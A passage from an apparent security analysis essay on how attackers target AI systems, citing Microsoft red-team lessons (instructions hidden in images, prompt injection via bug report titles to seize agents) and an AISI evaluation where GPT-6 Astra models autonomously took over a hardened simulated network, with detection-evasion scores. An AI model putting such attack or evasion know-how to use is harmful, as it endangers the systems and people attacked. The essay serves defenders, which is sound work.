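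Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, reached a similar conclusion in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* in January 2025. One of its eight lessons is that attackers don't need to compute gradients to break an AI system. In one example, an outdated component in a video-processing application let an attacker make the server send requests on their behalf, which would have worked without a model. In another, the team got a model to produce harmful content by putting the instructions inside an image.

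Microsoft's experience is useful because the same team could attack either the model or the software around it. But the paper gives lessons and examples without counting how often each route worked, and a company's own testers may choose different targets than criminals would.

Both papers support the view that attackers prefer simple methods. This preference does not imply that they avoid the model, since the blurred logos and the instructions in the image were simple attacks on a model.

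The difference matters more now that many models accept instructions in ordinary language. In 2022, a defender could reasonably expect many attacks on a model to require special knowledge or a lot of trial and error. By 2026, the title of a bug report could be enough to trick a model, and if the model was running as an agent with a command line, the attacker could then take control of a machine. A better argument for concentrating on infrastructure is that permissions determine how much damage a successful trick can do. The old argument, that attackers avoid models because attacking them is difficult, has become much weaker.

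### Attacks missing from the public record

Attacks are more likely to become public when they are easy to notice. LLMjacking leaves the victim with a bill, and a malicious release can reach thousands of people, any of whom might report it. But someone who copies a model by querying it may look like an ordinary paying customer. Infrastructure attacks are therefore probably overrepresented in the public record, although nobody knows by how much.

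In the survey published by IBM (2025), 13% of organisations reported a breach of their AI models or applications, and another 8% didn't know whether they'd had one. If all of that 8% had been breached, the total would have been 21%.

Break-ins through infrastructure can also go unnoticed. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes tests in which the US cybersecurity agency's staff took over large parts of two organisations' networks. One organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. The other detected nothing, so if the testers had been criminals, it would not have known there was a break-in to disclose.

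Like Tenable, the companies that publish these figures sell products for the kinds of problem they count, although their figures may well be accurate. Companies that sell model testing have the opposite incentive. In a fairer comparison, skilled testers would attack many real AI systems with the same budget, choose their own routes, and publish their failures as well as their successes.

### Two models that took over a hardened network

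The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, without human help (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). Unlike an earlier AISI network, Zero Energy has no route in that its designers planted.

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The network has three separate Windows environments: corporate, management and research. Its defences include automated protection against malware, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

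The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems. Their task was to recover the stored hash of the research environment's administrator password. An attacker can often log in with this type of hash without knowing the password.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
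| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The Astra models designed experiments, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks. It had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took five hours and cost about $50.

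AISI turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the test, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. Other conditions affected how difficult the task was.

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| No security team watching or responding | Easier |
| A setup error let the models reach protected internal services from the start | Easier |
| Credential Guard, which protects login data on Windows machines, was off | Easier |
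| The machines lacked recent security updates | Easier |
| The models had no internet access | Harder |
| The models had no human guidance | Harder |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, since there were fewer ways in but also less to search |

The setup error weakens the test as evidence about breaking in from outside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that, in AISI's view, the models effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The next version of the test will assess outside and inside starting points separately. The error matters less for lateral movement, which by definition begins with a foothold. The test's lack of cloud services is a bigger limitation here, because most of the real attackers in the seven cases used cloud roles, service accounts or tokens.

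The July attack on Hugging Face partly fills that gap. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but others ran on an unreleased model, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a model that can't defeat a carefully designed network may be able to defeat one where several clusters share an unrestricted account.

Models may be less able to evade detection than to attack networks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports average success rates in simulated network attacks of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tasks that involved evading detection, the two scored 52% and 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, whereas AISI saw the same model take over a hardened network. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and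 Zero Energy lacked some common protections.

### Lateral movement in hours instead of weeks

Many threat modellers assume that moving through a network takes time and skill. At $168 a run, an attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 59 attempts. Each attempt would probably be less likely to succeed against a real company, but the attacker needs only one success. Because expertise is cheaper, some of the defences RAND reserves for state-level threats may belong at lower security levels.

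Most attackers can't currently use GPT-6.2 Astra as AISI did. OpenAI offers a version with fewer restrictions only to approved security users, according to Thesis9. Models with downloadable weights require no such approval. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that these models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cybersecurity tasks. If that gap held, a downloadable model would match GPT-6.2 Astra at these tasks between March and June 2027. But AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

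Speed also changes which defences are useful. An attack that began at 6 pm and took the median 15.4 hours would end before 9:30 the next morning. According to Security Management, the organisations in IBM's 2026 survey took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. A weekly log review can't stop an attack that takes less than a day, though it can still help establish what happened.

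The insurer's attack graph doesn't depend on an attacker's speed, because a link either exists or doesn't. But a security team that left a link in place because using it seemed to require unusual skill should now reconsider that decision. Security teams should also expect attackers to find more links that nobody granted, such as unknown software flaws, which removing permissions won't close.

The models' weaker results at evading detection suggest that monitoring is worth the expense if alerts lead to a quick response. A small company can't always have staff available to respond, but it can automatically disconnect a machine or suspend an account when, for example, a node requests permissions it has never needed. Automatic responses will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, so the company should try them first on the machines that handle untrusted files.
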